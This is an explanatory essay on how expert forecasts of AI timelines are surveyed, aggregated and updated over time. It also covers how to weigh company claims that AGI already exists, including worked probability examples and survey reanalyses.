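# Updating Expert Forecasts of AI Timelines and Assessing Claims That Advanced AI Already Exists

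## What timeline forecasts say and what an existence claim asserts

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some advanced level of ability or influence on society. They come from surveys of AI researchers, platforms on which forecasters compete or bet, and models that project trends in computing power and measured performance. Governments and companies use them to judge how soon they need to prepare. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models had all moved toward earlier dates over about five years.

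Timeline forecasts go out of date as time passes and new systems appear, so they need revision. Occasionally a company, or someone who knows something about its unreleased work, reports that the predicted system already exists.

### What a survey answer looks like

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers. The 2,778 respondents answered in autumn 2023, and all had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half were shown fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the number of years, while the other half were shown fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and filled in the probabilities.

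A hypothetical respondent in autumn 2023 gives a 10% chance that the system will exist by 2028, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2063. She thinks it will probably not exist by 2028, since she gives a 90% chance that it will arrive later or never. She gives a 40% chance that it will arrive between 2040 and 2063, and the remaining 10% covers all later years and the possibility that nobody ever builds it.

Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, using a gamma distribution (a standard lopsided shape with a long tail of late dates), and then averaged the curves. The result is an arrival distribution, written F(t), which gives the probability that AI has reached the milestone by year t. The median year is the year in which a curve reaches 50%, which is 2040 for this respondent.

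Quoting only the forecaster's median year, 2040, leaves out most of her answers and what they imply. A gamma curve close to her three points gives a probability of roughly 4% for arrival by autumn 2026. Another forecaster with the same median but more confidence in it might give a probability close to zero.

### The milestones

Grace and colleagues asked respondents about two very advanced milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines can do every task without human help, and do it better and at lower cost than people can. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. For both milestones, the researchers told respondents to set aside work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

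In the averaged answers, HLMI reached a 10% probability in 2027 and 50% in 2047, while FAOL reached 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116. The 69-year gap between the 50% dates is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two milestones ought to arrive close together. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, though they thought the wording and order of the questions might be responsible. Any date quoted from this survey as "the experts' date" therefore depends heavily on which milestone is used.

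Researchers have also used the label HLMI for a much easier test. Sarma and colleagues take their definition from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which HLMI meant systems able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The 2047 date applies only to the harder test of performing every task at lower cost.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more familiar and looser term. Broadly, it means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open what "most" means and which tasks count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a much more exact test. To qualify, a system must be commercially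 available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

Transformative AI is a different sort of milestone because it is defined by its effects. In a 2016 post for the funder Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. An extraordinarily capable machine could still fail to be transformative if people rarely used it.

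Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. People then build it into widely used products, and finally it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. HLMI and FAOL, as the 2023 survey worded them, concern whether a capability exists. The RAND review describes FAOL as also requiring economic deployment, but the survey's instruction to think of feasibility rules that out. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AGI has not arrived until someone sells it, and transformative AI belongs to the third stage.

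The stages can be decades apart. American manufacturing took two to four decades to show sector-wide productivity gains from electricity. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

### Changing a probability on evidence

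Updating a forecast means changing a probability in response to new evidence. How far it should change depends on how probable the hypothesis was beforehand and how well the evidence distinguishes it from its rival. The likelihood ratio measures the second factor. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the rival is true.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 4% chance that a certain company has built AGI, and the company then calls a press conference without saying why. If a company with AGI would be twice as likely to do this as a company without it, the likelihood ratio is two, and the observer's estimate should rise to about 8%. The press conference is evidence that the company has AGI, but that remains unlikely. If companies without AGI were just as likely to call such a conference, the estimate should stay at 4%.

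Each month without an announcement also lowers the probability that a company has AGI, if a company with AGI would almost certainly have announced it by now. Silence is much weaker evidence if the company would have had reasons to keep AGI secret.

### Three kinds of existence claim

An existence claim is a statement that someone has already built a system that meets an advanced-AI milestone, or a working prototype of one. Such claims come from little-known groups, from leading laboratories presenting a product, and from insiders or rumors about systems that outsiders cannot use. Outsiders can check much more about some of these claims than about others.

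Integral AI, a company founded by two former Google researchers, announced that it had successfully tested the "world's first AGI-capable model". Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Researcher Seeks to Transform Japan's Robots With AI* (2026) describes a 15-person start-up that has worked with the auto-parts maker Denso since 2021 on teaching industrial robots. The company judged its model by three criteria of its own: the system must teach itself new skills in unfamiliar domains without existing datasets or human help, do so without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects, and use no more energy than a person learning the same skill. None of these criteria specifies how many skills the system needs or how well it must work compared with a human professional. A robot could meet all three and still fall far short of HLMI, or of AGI as OpenAI's charter describes it. The press release mentions robots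 that learned new skills unsupervised but contains no test results.

Prothean Systems, also little known, announced that it had "surpassed AGI" and did offer a number, saying its system had solved all 400 tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, in 0.887 seconds. In *Notes on Prothean AI*, the blogger aphyr examined the public material and found that the benchmark has 1,000 public training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks, but no set of 400 evaluation tasks. The company had not published the code that researchers were supposed to use for verification, and its instructions gave a download address that did not exist. Its online demonstration, advertised as working without servers, sent queries to Wikipedia and to a hosted database. A feature that supposedly linked two concepts by meaning worked by counting the letters in them. aphyr checked all of this using only the benchmark's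 documentation and a browser, without access to the claimed system.

When a leading laboratory claims at a product launch to have reached AGI, a powerful system clearly exists, and much of the dispute is about what the term covers. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Customers and independent testers can try such a model, but they have no agreed standard to judge it by. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared the launch with the charter's wording, but the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Brockman gave no definition, test or threshold. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker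 Nvidia, also gave none when he said the same month that AGI had arrived.

Reports about unreleased systems are the hardest to check because the system, and usually the evidence for it, stays inside the company. That alone does not make them implausible. Sarma and colleagues expect an advanced capability to exist first within the organization that developed it, and note that legal, regulatory or strategic constraints could keep it there for some time. For example, Fried reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model's hacking abilities could reach the company's "critical" threshold. Franzen opened his launch story by saying that the rumors had all been true. But one confirmed rumor is weak evidence about rumors in general, because those that prove false seldom get a follow-up article.

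### One curve for both questions

A forecast gives the probability that the system will have arrived by each future date, and an existence claim is that it has already arrived. A forecast made some years ago therefore includes a probability that an existence claim made now is true. For the respondent who answered in 2023, the probability of arrival by autumn 2026 was about 4%.

Suppose she now hears a claim that her milestone has arrived. If she becomes certain that it is true, her curve jumps to 100% at the present date and her 2040 median no longer applies. If she becomes certain that it is false, she spreads the 4% over the years ahead, which moves her median slightly later. If she thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, her curve stands at 50% today, so her median year is 2026 and she can no longer give 2040 as her forecast.

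Removing the early part of the curve also takes care, because a forecaster who has seen no product that meets the milestone knows only that nobody has released one. A company could still have one internally, and how confidently the forecaster can rule that out depends on how soon outsiders would hear of it.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys monthly. The institute asked them how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and in what year that would happen. The experts are therefore forecasting when most of the panel will accept an existence claim, which could be later than when the claim becomes true.

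In spring 2026 the median year in those answers was 2050, conditional on such agreement coming before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. In September Brockman ended the Astra briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." In November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecast that superhuman AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. If all three statements were about the same event, they would place it 24 years away, in the present and one year away, respectively.

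The panel and the AI Futures Project define their milestones differently, and Brockman named no criterion. The panel's AGI is a product on the market that outperforms strong professionals in every desk-based occupation, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists. The AI Futures Project's milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), is reached when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. A system could reach it while remaining mediocre at law or accounting.

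Definitions do not explain the whole gap. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked about something fairly similar, and its median expert gave only a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, even assuming that it comes this century. The panel answered in April and May, before Astra's release and the measurements that most moved the November forecast, so six months of new information may explain part of the remaining disagreement.

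## How to tell a change of opinion from a change of survey

The median year forecast in surveys of AI researchers can change from one survey to the next even if no researcher changes their mind. The organizers may have worded the milestone differently, asked for a probability instead of a date, invited different people, or changed how they processed the answers. Some of these changes can shift the median by decades, so readers have to rule them out before treating the difference between two surveys as a change of opinion.

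Most of the evidence on this comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 wave surveyed 2,778 researchers and produced a median forecast of 2047 for HLMI.

### From raw answers to a headline year

The analysts turn each respondent's three answers into a curve, combine the curves and find the year when the combined curve crosses 50%. Respondents never see these curves.

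Grace and colleagues used gamma curves, which have two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. A gamma curve can therefore pass through two points but usually not through three. Grace and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors, Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)², where pᵢ is the probability the respondent gave for a year and qᵢ is the curve's value for that year.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the 2023 answers and found that fitting curves to them by squared error sometimes badly distorts what people said. Squared error penalises a gap of five percentage points near 99% no more than the same gap near 50%, although the first is a much bigger change of belief. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to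 one in 5,000. Adamczewski judged that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He tried a penalty that is more sensitive near 0% and 100%, and then more flexible curves that could pass through all three points. Neither changed the combined result much, since most of the original fits were acceptable.

How the analysts combine the curves matters more. Grace and colleagues averaged all the respondents' probabilities for each year t, so that F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n. Adamczewski preferred the median probability for each year.

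Suppose five respondents give probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 80% for arrival by 2040. Their mean is about 26% and their median is 5%. For 2090 they give 20%, 60%, 95%, 99% and 100%, with a mean of about 75% and a median of 95%. The median curve therefore starts lower than the mean curve and ends higher. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and each of the four single occupations in the survey. A median curve makes the group look more confident than a mean curve does, even though both summarize the same answers.

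It isn't obvious whether the mean or the median is better. The mean gives weight to a minority who expect an early arrival, which is useful if they might know something. But it barely changes if a respondent says 0.1% instead of 1%. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which is more sensitive to such differences. Adamczewski could not use it here because many respondents' curves are at practically 0% or 100% in any given year, and one such curve pulls the whole aggregate to the same extreme. He said his confidence that the median is an improvement was "very low".

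Averaging the years instead of the probabilities gives a useless result. The median respondent thought HLMI would be 90% likely in 50 years, but the mean answer was about 457,000 years. Grace and colleagues had entered "never" as 100 million years, and a few such answers dominate the mean.

Adamczewski also merged the answers about HLMI and FAOL, giving each equal weight, because he considers them two ways of asking about the same thing. The table compares his preferred curve with the one produced by the original method.

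| Milestone and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The median years of 2047 in the original paper and 2073 in the reanalysis come from the same people's answers, given in the same October, so the 26-year difference doesn't show that researchers pushed their forecast back. Most of the difference comes from merging the two milestones, since Adamczewski found that his method and the original one give similar median years when HLMI and FAOL are kept apart.

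He merged the HLMI and FAOL forecasts because readers pick one number anyway. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the much later FAOL date. Merging makes it harder to report only the earlier date, but it also produces a forecast for a milestone that nobody was asked about.

A single curve also hides how much respondents disagree. For automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, the middle half of Adamczewski's merged curves runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. Respondents nearly split into two camps on FAOL. Their probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, so an average in the middle describes very few people's views. If some respondents moved from one camp to the other, the headline year could jump by decades even if no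 one else changed their forecast.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

A person with one consistent view would give compatible answers whether the survey asked for years or for probabilities, but the respondents as a group did not. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the chance of HLMI reached 50% after 17 years (2040) among people asked for a year, and after 34 years (2057) among people asked for a probability.

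The raw answers show the same thing without any curve fitting. When one group was asked how long it would take for HLMI to become as likely as not, the median answer was 20 years. The other group was asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years, and its median answers were 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. Because AI Impacts assigned the wording at random, the two groups should have held much the same opinions, so the difference must come from the question.

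The gap between HLMI and FAOL adds to this. FAOL respondents asked for a year put the 50% point 70 years away. Those asked for probabilities gave a median of only 10% within 50 years. So if the question is roughly when machines will be able to do all human work, the typical answer in October 2023 ranged from 2043 to well after 2073, depending on which version of the question a respondent received.

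Grace and colleagues do not know which form gives more accurate forecasts, and they weight the two equally. They say effects this large suggest that even the combined answer to any one question is not an accurate guide. But a biased question can still measure change if the organizers keep asking it. If its wording makes every answer ten years too late, it does so in both waves, and subtracting one result from the other removes the error.

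In the first AI Impacts survey, the organizers accidentally gave HLMI respondents a longest horizon of 40 years, while the other questions had 50. They have kept the 40 ever since so that the survey waves remain comparable.

### The surveys since 2012

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. As Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported, the median respondent gave an even chance for some time around 2040 to 2050 and a nine-in-ten chance by 2075. The AI Impacts surveys followed, with these aggregate results as Grace and colleagues recalculated them in 2023:

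| Wave | Respondents | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Across the surveys, the median forecast for HLMI moved from about 2045 to 2061 and then back to 2047. The move to 2061 probably doesn't reflect a change of opinion, because Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI was much easier to meet than the AI Impacts definition. Experts whose opinions had not changed would be expected to give a later date for the harder test.

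Between 2016 and 2022 the wording stayed the same and the HLMI median moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) described the timeline as about eight years shorter because the expected wait had dropped from 45 years to 37. Both descriptions are correct, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, and a forecaster who never revises a date will report a shorter wait each time. The other two years depend on a 2022 median of 2059, which AI Impacts later recalculated as 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning. Comparing calendar years is therefore the better way to tell whether forecasters have updated, though a difference of a year or two may only reflect data processing.

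The FAOL forecast moved the other way in the same period, from 2138 to 2164. There is no obvious reason for researchers to expect all tasks to be automated slightly sooner but all occupations 26 years later. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, and their answers were extremely spread out, so chance is a plausible explanation.

### Was the 13-year fall real?

Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI median fell from 2060 to 2047. Sarma and colleagues and many others cite this drop as a sign that experts have revised their timelines. A real change of opinion is plausible, because ChatGPT, GPT-4 and much public argument about AI arrived in the 14 months between the two waves, but the survey also changed.

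The most visible difference between the two surveys was whom they invited. In 2022 AI Impacts invited people who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. If researchers at the new venues expected HLMI sooner, including them would have lowered the median even if nobody had changed their mind. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML with the full sample and found very similar opinions wherever they checked. This is the most direct test available, and it is strong evidence that the new venues don't explain the drop in the median.

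A change in the national make-up of the sample could also matter, because respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. If their share had doubled from 20% to 40%, the aggregate forecast would have moved forward by roughly two years. Even if their share had risen from zero to 100%, the forecast would have moved by about 11 years, which is still less than the 13-year shift. Changes in seniority are also unlikely to explain the shift, since time spent in the field and number of citations made no significant difference to the HLMI forecasts.

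Non-response could also bias the results. In 2023 AI Impacts reached 18,459 working addresses, and 15% responded. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defense of the method, Grace writes that the invitation was vague about the topic, that the organizers paid respondents, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. She also reports that people who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, so a representative survey would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Such bias distorts the comparison between waves only if it changed from one to the next. It may have changed, since AI Impacts has experimented with payments and other details over the years, but it would take a large change to produce a 13-year shift.

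The questions were nearly identical, and the split between the two answer forms cannot explain the fall. Even the 2023 respondents who received the form that produces later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both forms combined in 2022.

Chance is less of a concern for HLMI than for FAOL, because 461 people answered the HLMI question in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023. For FAOL, Grace and colleagues tested the fall from 2164 to 2116 among respondents who were asked to give years, and found it statistically significant (p = 0.0052). If nothing had changed, a difference that large would occur by chance about once in 200 times.

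So the 2023 respondents did expect human-level AI sooner than the 2022 respondents had, but the change of opinion was smaller than the 13-year shift suggests. By the original method, the 2023 curve for HLMI passes 50% in 2047 and does not reach 80% until 2110. Because the curve climbs so slowly, a small rise in probability moves the 50% date by many years. The 2022 curve gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. A straight line between the 50% and 80% points of the 2023 curve gives 56% for that year, and the curve itself probably runs a little above the line, perhaps near 60%. If so, the 13-year shift corresponds to a rise of about ten percentage points in the chance of HLMI by 2060. The 48-year shift in FAOL comes from an even flatter curve, which takes more than seven centuries to rise from 50% to 80%.

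The forecasts for narrower abilities also suggest a modest change. The 2022 and 2023 waves shared 32 specific tasks, such as transcribing speech or playing a new computer game. The expected date moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Respondents expected most of these tasks to be less than ten years off, so the dates had less room to move. Still, one year is a smaller share of such a wait than 13 years is of 38. Researchers seem to have changed their general outlook more than their estimates of particular abilities.

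The early end of the curve matters most for a claim that the system already exists, and it changed little. The year with a 10% chance of HLMI moved from 2029 to 2027, and in 2016 it had been 2025. Over the whole seven years, the typical forecast moved earlier in the middle of the curve and slightly later at the early end.

The 2047 figure is no longer the latest. AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace was still describing its results as "coming soon", and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues took the 2023 wave as the most recent large survey. AI Impacts has since published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle ends with "sooner than we thought". That suggests that expectations moved earlier again, or at least did not move back later. But the respondents answered in 2024 and had seen none of the systems of the past two years, so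 even these forecasts need revision.

### Asking the same people again

The AI Impacts surveys draw a new sample each time, which limits what they can show about whether individuals update. AI research has been growing fast, and in 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area for only five years. Some researchers who published in 2021 had left by the next wave, and others had joined. If the newcomers chose the field because they expected major advances soon, the median forecast would move earlier because the profession's membership had changed, even if no individual had revised a forecast in light of new evidence or for any other reason.

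A panel removes this problem by putting the same question to the same people twice. Each person's temperament, training and way of reading the question affect both answers, so their effects largely cancel out when the answers are compared. But people drop out, and those who stay may be unusually interested in the subject. Panelists may also remember their earlier answer and stick to it to be consistent, which would make opinion look more stable than it is.

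There is little panel evidence on timelines. In 2019 Baobao Zhang, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers, including some who had answered a 2016 survey, for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Among these repeat respondents, the median year for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. This 14-year shift was about as large as the fall that attracted so much attention in 2023, but it was not statistically significant. The answers varied so much that a group of this size could easily produce such a difference with no underlying change. The result therefore does not show that researchers became more skeptical between 2016 and 2019, though it does make it unlikely that they were rapidly revising toward earlier dates.

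The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a much better instrument. It includes both experts and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In summer 2025 the institute asked panelists how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card. Level 8 includes electricity, level 9 agriculture and level 10 the rise of humans. Panelists gave a probability for each level, and the institute used these probabilities to calculate each person's average level.

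The Forecasting Research Institute asked again in April and May 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 in 2025 and level 8 in 2026.

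Of the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point, and 11% fell by more than a point. If those shares apply to the 264, about 40 people rose and about 29 fell by that much over nine months in which all of them could follow the same news. Surveying new people each time could not have revealed this, because the opposite movements would mostly have canceled out in the totals.

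The figures support a small average shift toward greater impact, stronger among the superforecasters, with a lot of individual disagreement about which way to revise. The three-quarters of the panel who stayed within one point may still have revised their views in response to the evidence. One point on this scale is the distance from electricity to agriculture, and someone who went from 7.5 to 8.4 counts as having stayed within it.

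### What the LEAP date means

The impact question is the only one in that wave that the institute repeated from 2025. Its AGI question was not a repeat, so the median of 2050 shows what the panel thought in spring 2026 but not whether its opinion had changed. The 2050 date also isn't comparable with the AI Impacts survey's 2047, although the two are close, because the surveys define their milestones differently. LEAP's AGI only has to do desk work but must be on sale, while the AI Impacts survey's HLMI must also do physical work and be cheaper than people, but need not be on sale.

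The 2050 date is also conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100. Multiplying the conditional probabilities (25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065) by the 80% chance of such agreement gives unconditional probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%. The unconditional median therefore falls between 2050 and 2065, and linear interpolation puts it at about 2057. These figures are approximate because the institute reports the median answer to each question separately, and the same expert may not be in the middle on both. Still, entering 50% for 2050 in an arrival distribution overstates the panel's forecast by about ten points. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

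An earlier LEAP result caused a dispute over what panelists had been asked. In LEAP's first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. Readers objected that this misreported the answers, because a predicted share of votes is not a probability that the scenario will happen. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, should have answered 20% for rapid even though their own probability for it was close to zero.

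The institute accepted the point and changed its report. It now reports that the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. This wording is clumsier, but it matches the question people were asked. The institute uses this method because a panel vote settles a vague question on a known date, which lets it reward accurate forecasts. But nobody can work out an expert's own probability of rapid progress from the share they predicted.

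The panel also judges the AGI question, but this objection doesn't apply to it. The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree, and either they will or they won't. Even so, someone who expects AGI in 2032, followed by a decade of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2042.

### Who gets asked

Even among experts, the choice of group can matter as much as the passage of several years. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes a group of forecasters who took part in a survey about AI in 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, while only 38% of the 2023 AI Impacts respondents gave such outcomes a chance of 10% or more.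 Epoch AI characterizes the forecasters as mostly junior AI professionals with views that are fairly common among people who work on AI safety.

The 2047 and 2030 dates come from different groups, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of two years of progress. People who think that advanced AI is near and dangerous have much more reason to go into AI safety than people who think it is a century away, so a survey of that community would have found early dates in 2023 as well. Its members may have thought about the question for longer than a typical conference author, which gives their dates some value, but their agreement is weak evidence because the shared belief is partly what brought them together.

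A similar divide separates people inside and outside the leading laboratories. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Those from universities were more skeptical than those from the laboratories about scenarios in which AI speeds up its own development explosively. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the size of the gap. Its direction could reflect what laboratory staff can see, including unreleased models, but it fits equally well with the fact that people who believe in such scenarios are more likely to apply for jobs there.

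Staff at Anthropic expect much more from AI by 2030 than the general public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company, found that 91% of its staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then. More than half of the staff also think that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of what they do in their jobs today, while only 5% of US workers think the same about theirs. Part of this second difference may come from the jobs themselves, since AI is better at programming than at nursing or plumbing. But the question about discoveries concerned the same event for everyone.

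With differences as large as these, a modest change in who answers can look like a widespread change of opinion. If one respondent in ten held the views of Anthropic's staff and the rest held those of the public, about 44% of the sample would expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If the survey were repeated a year later with one respondent in three from the first group, the figure would rise to 56% without anyone changing their mind.

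## How to update an old forecast by calculation

In autumn 2023, surveyed researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Someone using this forecast in December 2026 can partly update it by calculation, without a new survey. They can remove the probability assigned to the three years that passed without HLMI and adjust the rest of the curve for what people have learned since.

### Removing the years that have passed

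Let T be the year of arrival and s the present. If the system has not arrived yet, the probability that it will arrive by some later year t is

F(t | T > s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The numerator is the old forecast's probability that the system arrives between now and t. The denominator is its probability that the system arrives after now or never arrives. The division rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

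Grace and colleagues' averaged HLMI curve reaches 10% in 2027, so F(s) is about 0.09 at the end of 2026. If HLMI has not arrived by then, the chance of HLMI by 2047 falls from 50% to (0.50 − 0.09) / 0.91, or 45%. The new median is the year when the old curve reaches 0.09 + 0.91/2 = 0.545. A straight line from the curve's 50% point in 2047 to its 80% point in 2110 reaches 0.545 in 2056. The curve probably runs above that line, which would put the new median in the early 2050s.

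The median moves later even though the only new information is that HLMI hasn't arrived yet. The formula removes the probability assigned to years that have already passed and spreads it over the remaining years in proportion to their original probabilities, which pushes the halfway point further out. The chance of HLMI by a given date falls most, in relative terms, for near dates. For example, the chance by 2031 drops from 20% to 12%.

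When a period passes without transformative AI, the next period can become more likely even though the median forecast moves later. *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, breaks down a forecast by US presidential term. The forecast, from Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting transformative AI soon, gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to all later terms. If the current term ends without transformative AI, dividing the remaining shares by their total, 0.72, raises them to 49%, 18% and 33%. The median moves from mid-2031 to early 2033, assuming an even spread within each term.

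In autumn 2023 the survey's median for HLMI was about 24 years away, and three years later it is no closer. This can be reasonable, even if it looks evasive. It depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of arrival in the coming year if the system has not arrived before. With a constant hazard of 3% a year, the median is always about 23 years away. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts this with a rising hazard, using India's stock of nuclear warheads as an example. The stock had to pass through every number between about 160 and 200, so the chance of reaching 200 was tiny at first and grew each year. Someone who thinks AGI needs a known series of steps should expect the wait to shorten as developers complete them.

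The constant-hazard assumption is also useful when only one number from an old forecast is available. If the forecast gave a 50% chance of no HLMI within 24 years, and three years have passed, the chance of no HLMI in the remaining 21 years is 0.5^(21/24), or 55%. The chance that HLMI arrives by 2047 is therefore 45%, the same as the full curve gives.

Applying the formula to an average of many forecasts gives less weight to respondents who thought an early arrival more likely and have been somewhat less accurate so far. Suppose one respondent gave 18% by 2026 and 80% by 2047, and another gave 0% and 20%. Their averages are 9% and 50%, which the formula turns into 45% for 2047. If each respondent instead applies the formula to their own forecast, they get 76% and 20%, which average 48%. A new survey of the same two people would also give 48%, because their answers would have equal weight.

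Decades without AGI should greatly lower the estimate of a forecaster who expected AGI to be easy, but barely change the estimate of one who always thought it was hard. Open Philanthropy's work on "semi-informative priors" treated the history of AI research as a series of trials, each of which could have produced AGI. In one simple version, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1 / (n + 1/p), where p is the chance on the first trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* counts 65 yearly trials from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the field began, to 2021. Laplace's rule sets p at one half, and 65 failures lower the chance for the next year to 1 in 67. If p was 1 in 300, the same failures lower it only to 1 in 365. Open Philanthropy considered Laplace's starting value implausibly high.

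If the system could exist in secret, only part of the early probability should be removed. Suppose there is an 80% chance that outsiders would have heard of it by now if it existed. The 9% probability that the curve gave to arrival by 2026 then falls to about 2%.

### Weighing new evidence

The conditioning formula uses only the fact that the system doesn't exist yet. To account for other evidence, such as a test result or a year of disappointing progress, the forecaster needs a likelihood ratio.

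Suppose she divides the possibilities into a fast world, where AI research is speeding up sharply, and a slow world, where it isn't. She gives the fast world a probability of 0.25. She then picks something to look for over the next year, say an AI that completes a month-long software project alone. She thinks this has a probability of 0.8 in the fast world and 0.2 in the slow one. Multiplying gives her four possible outcomes:

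| | Fast world | Slow world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence appears | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 | 0.35 |
| It does not appear | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 | 0.65 |

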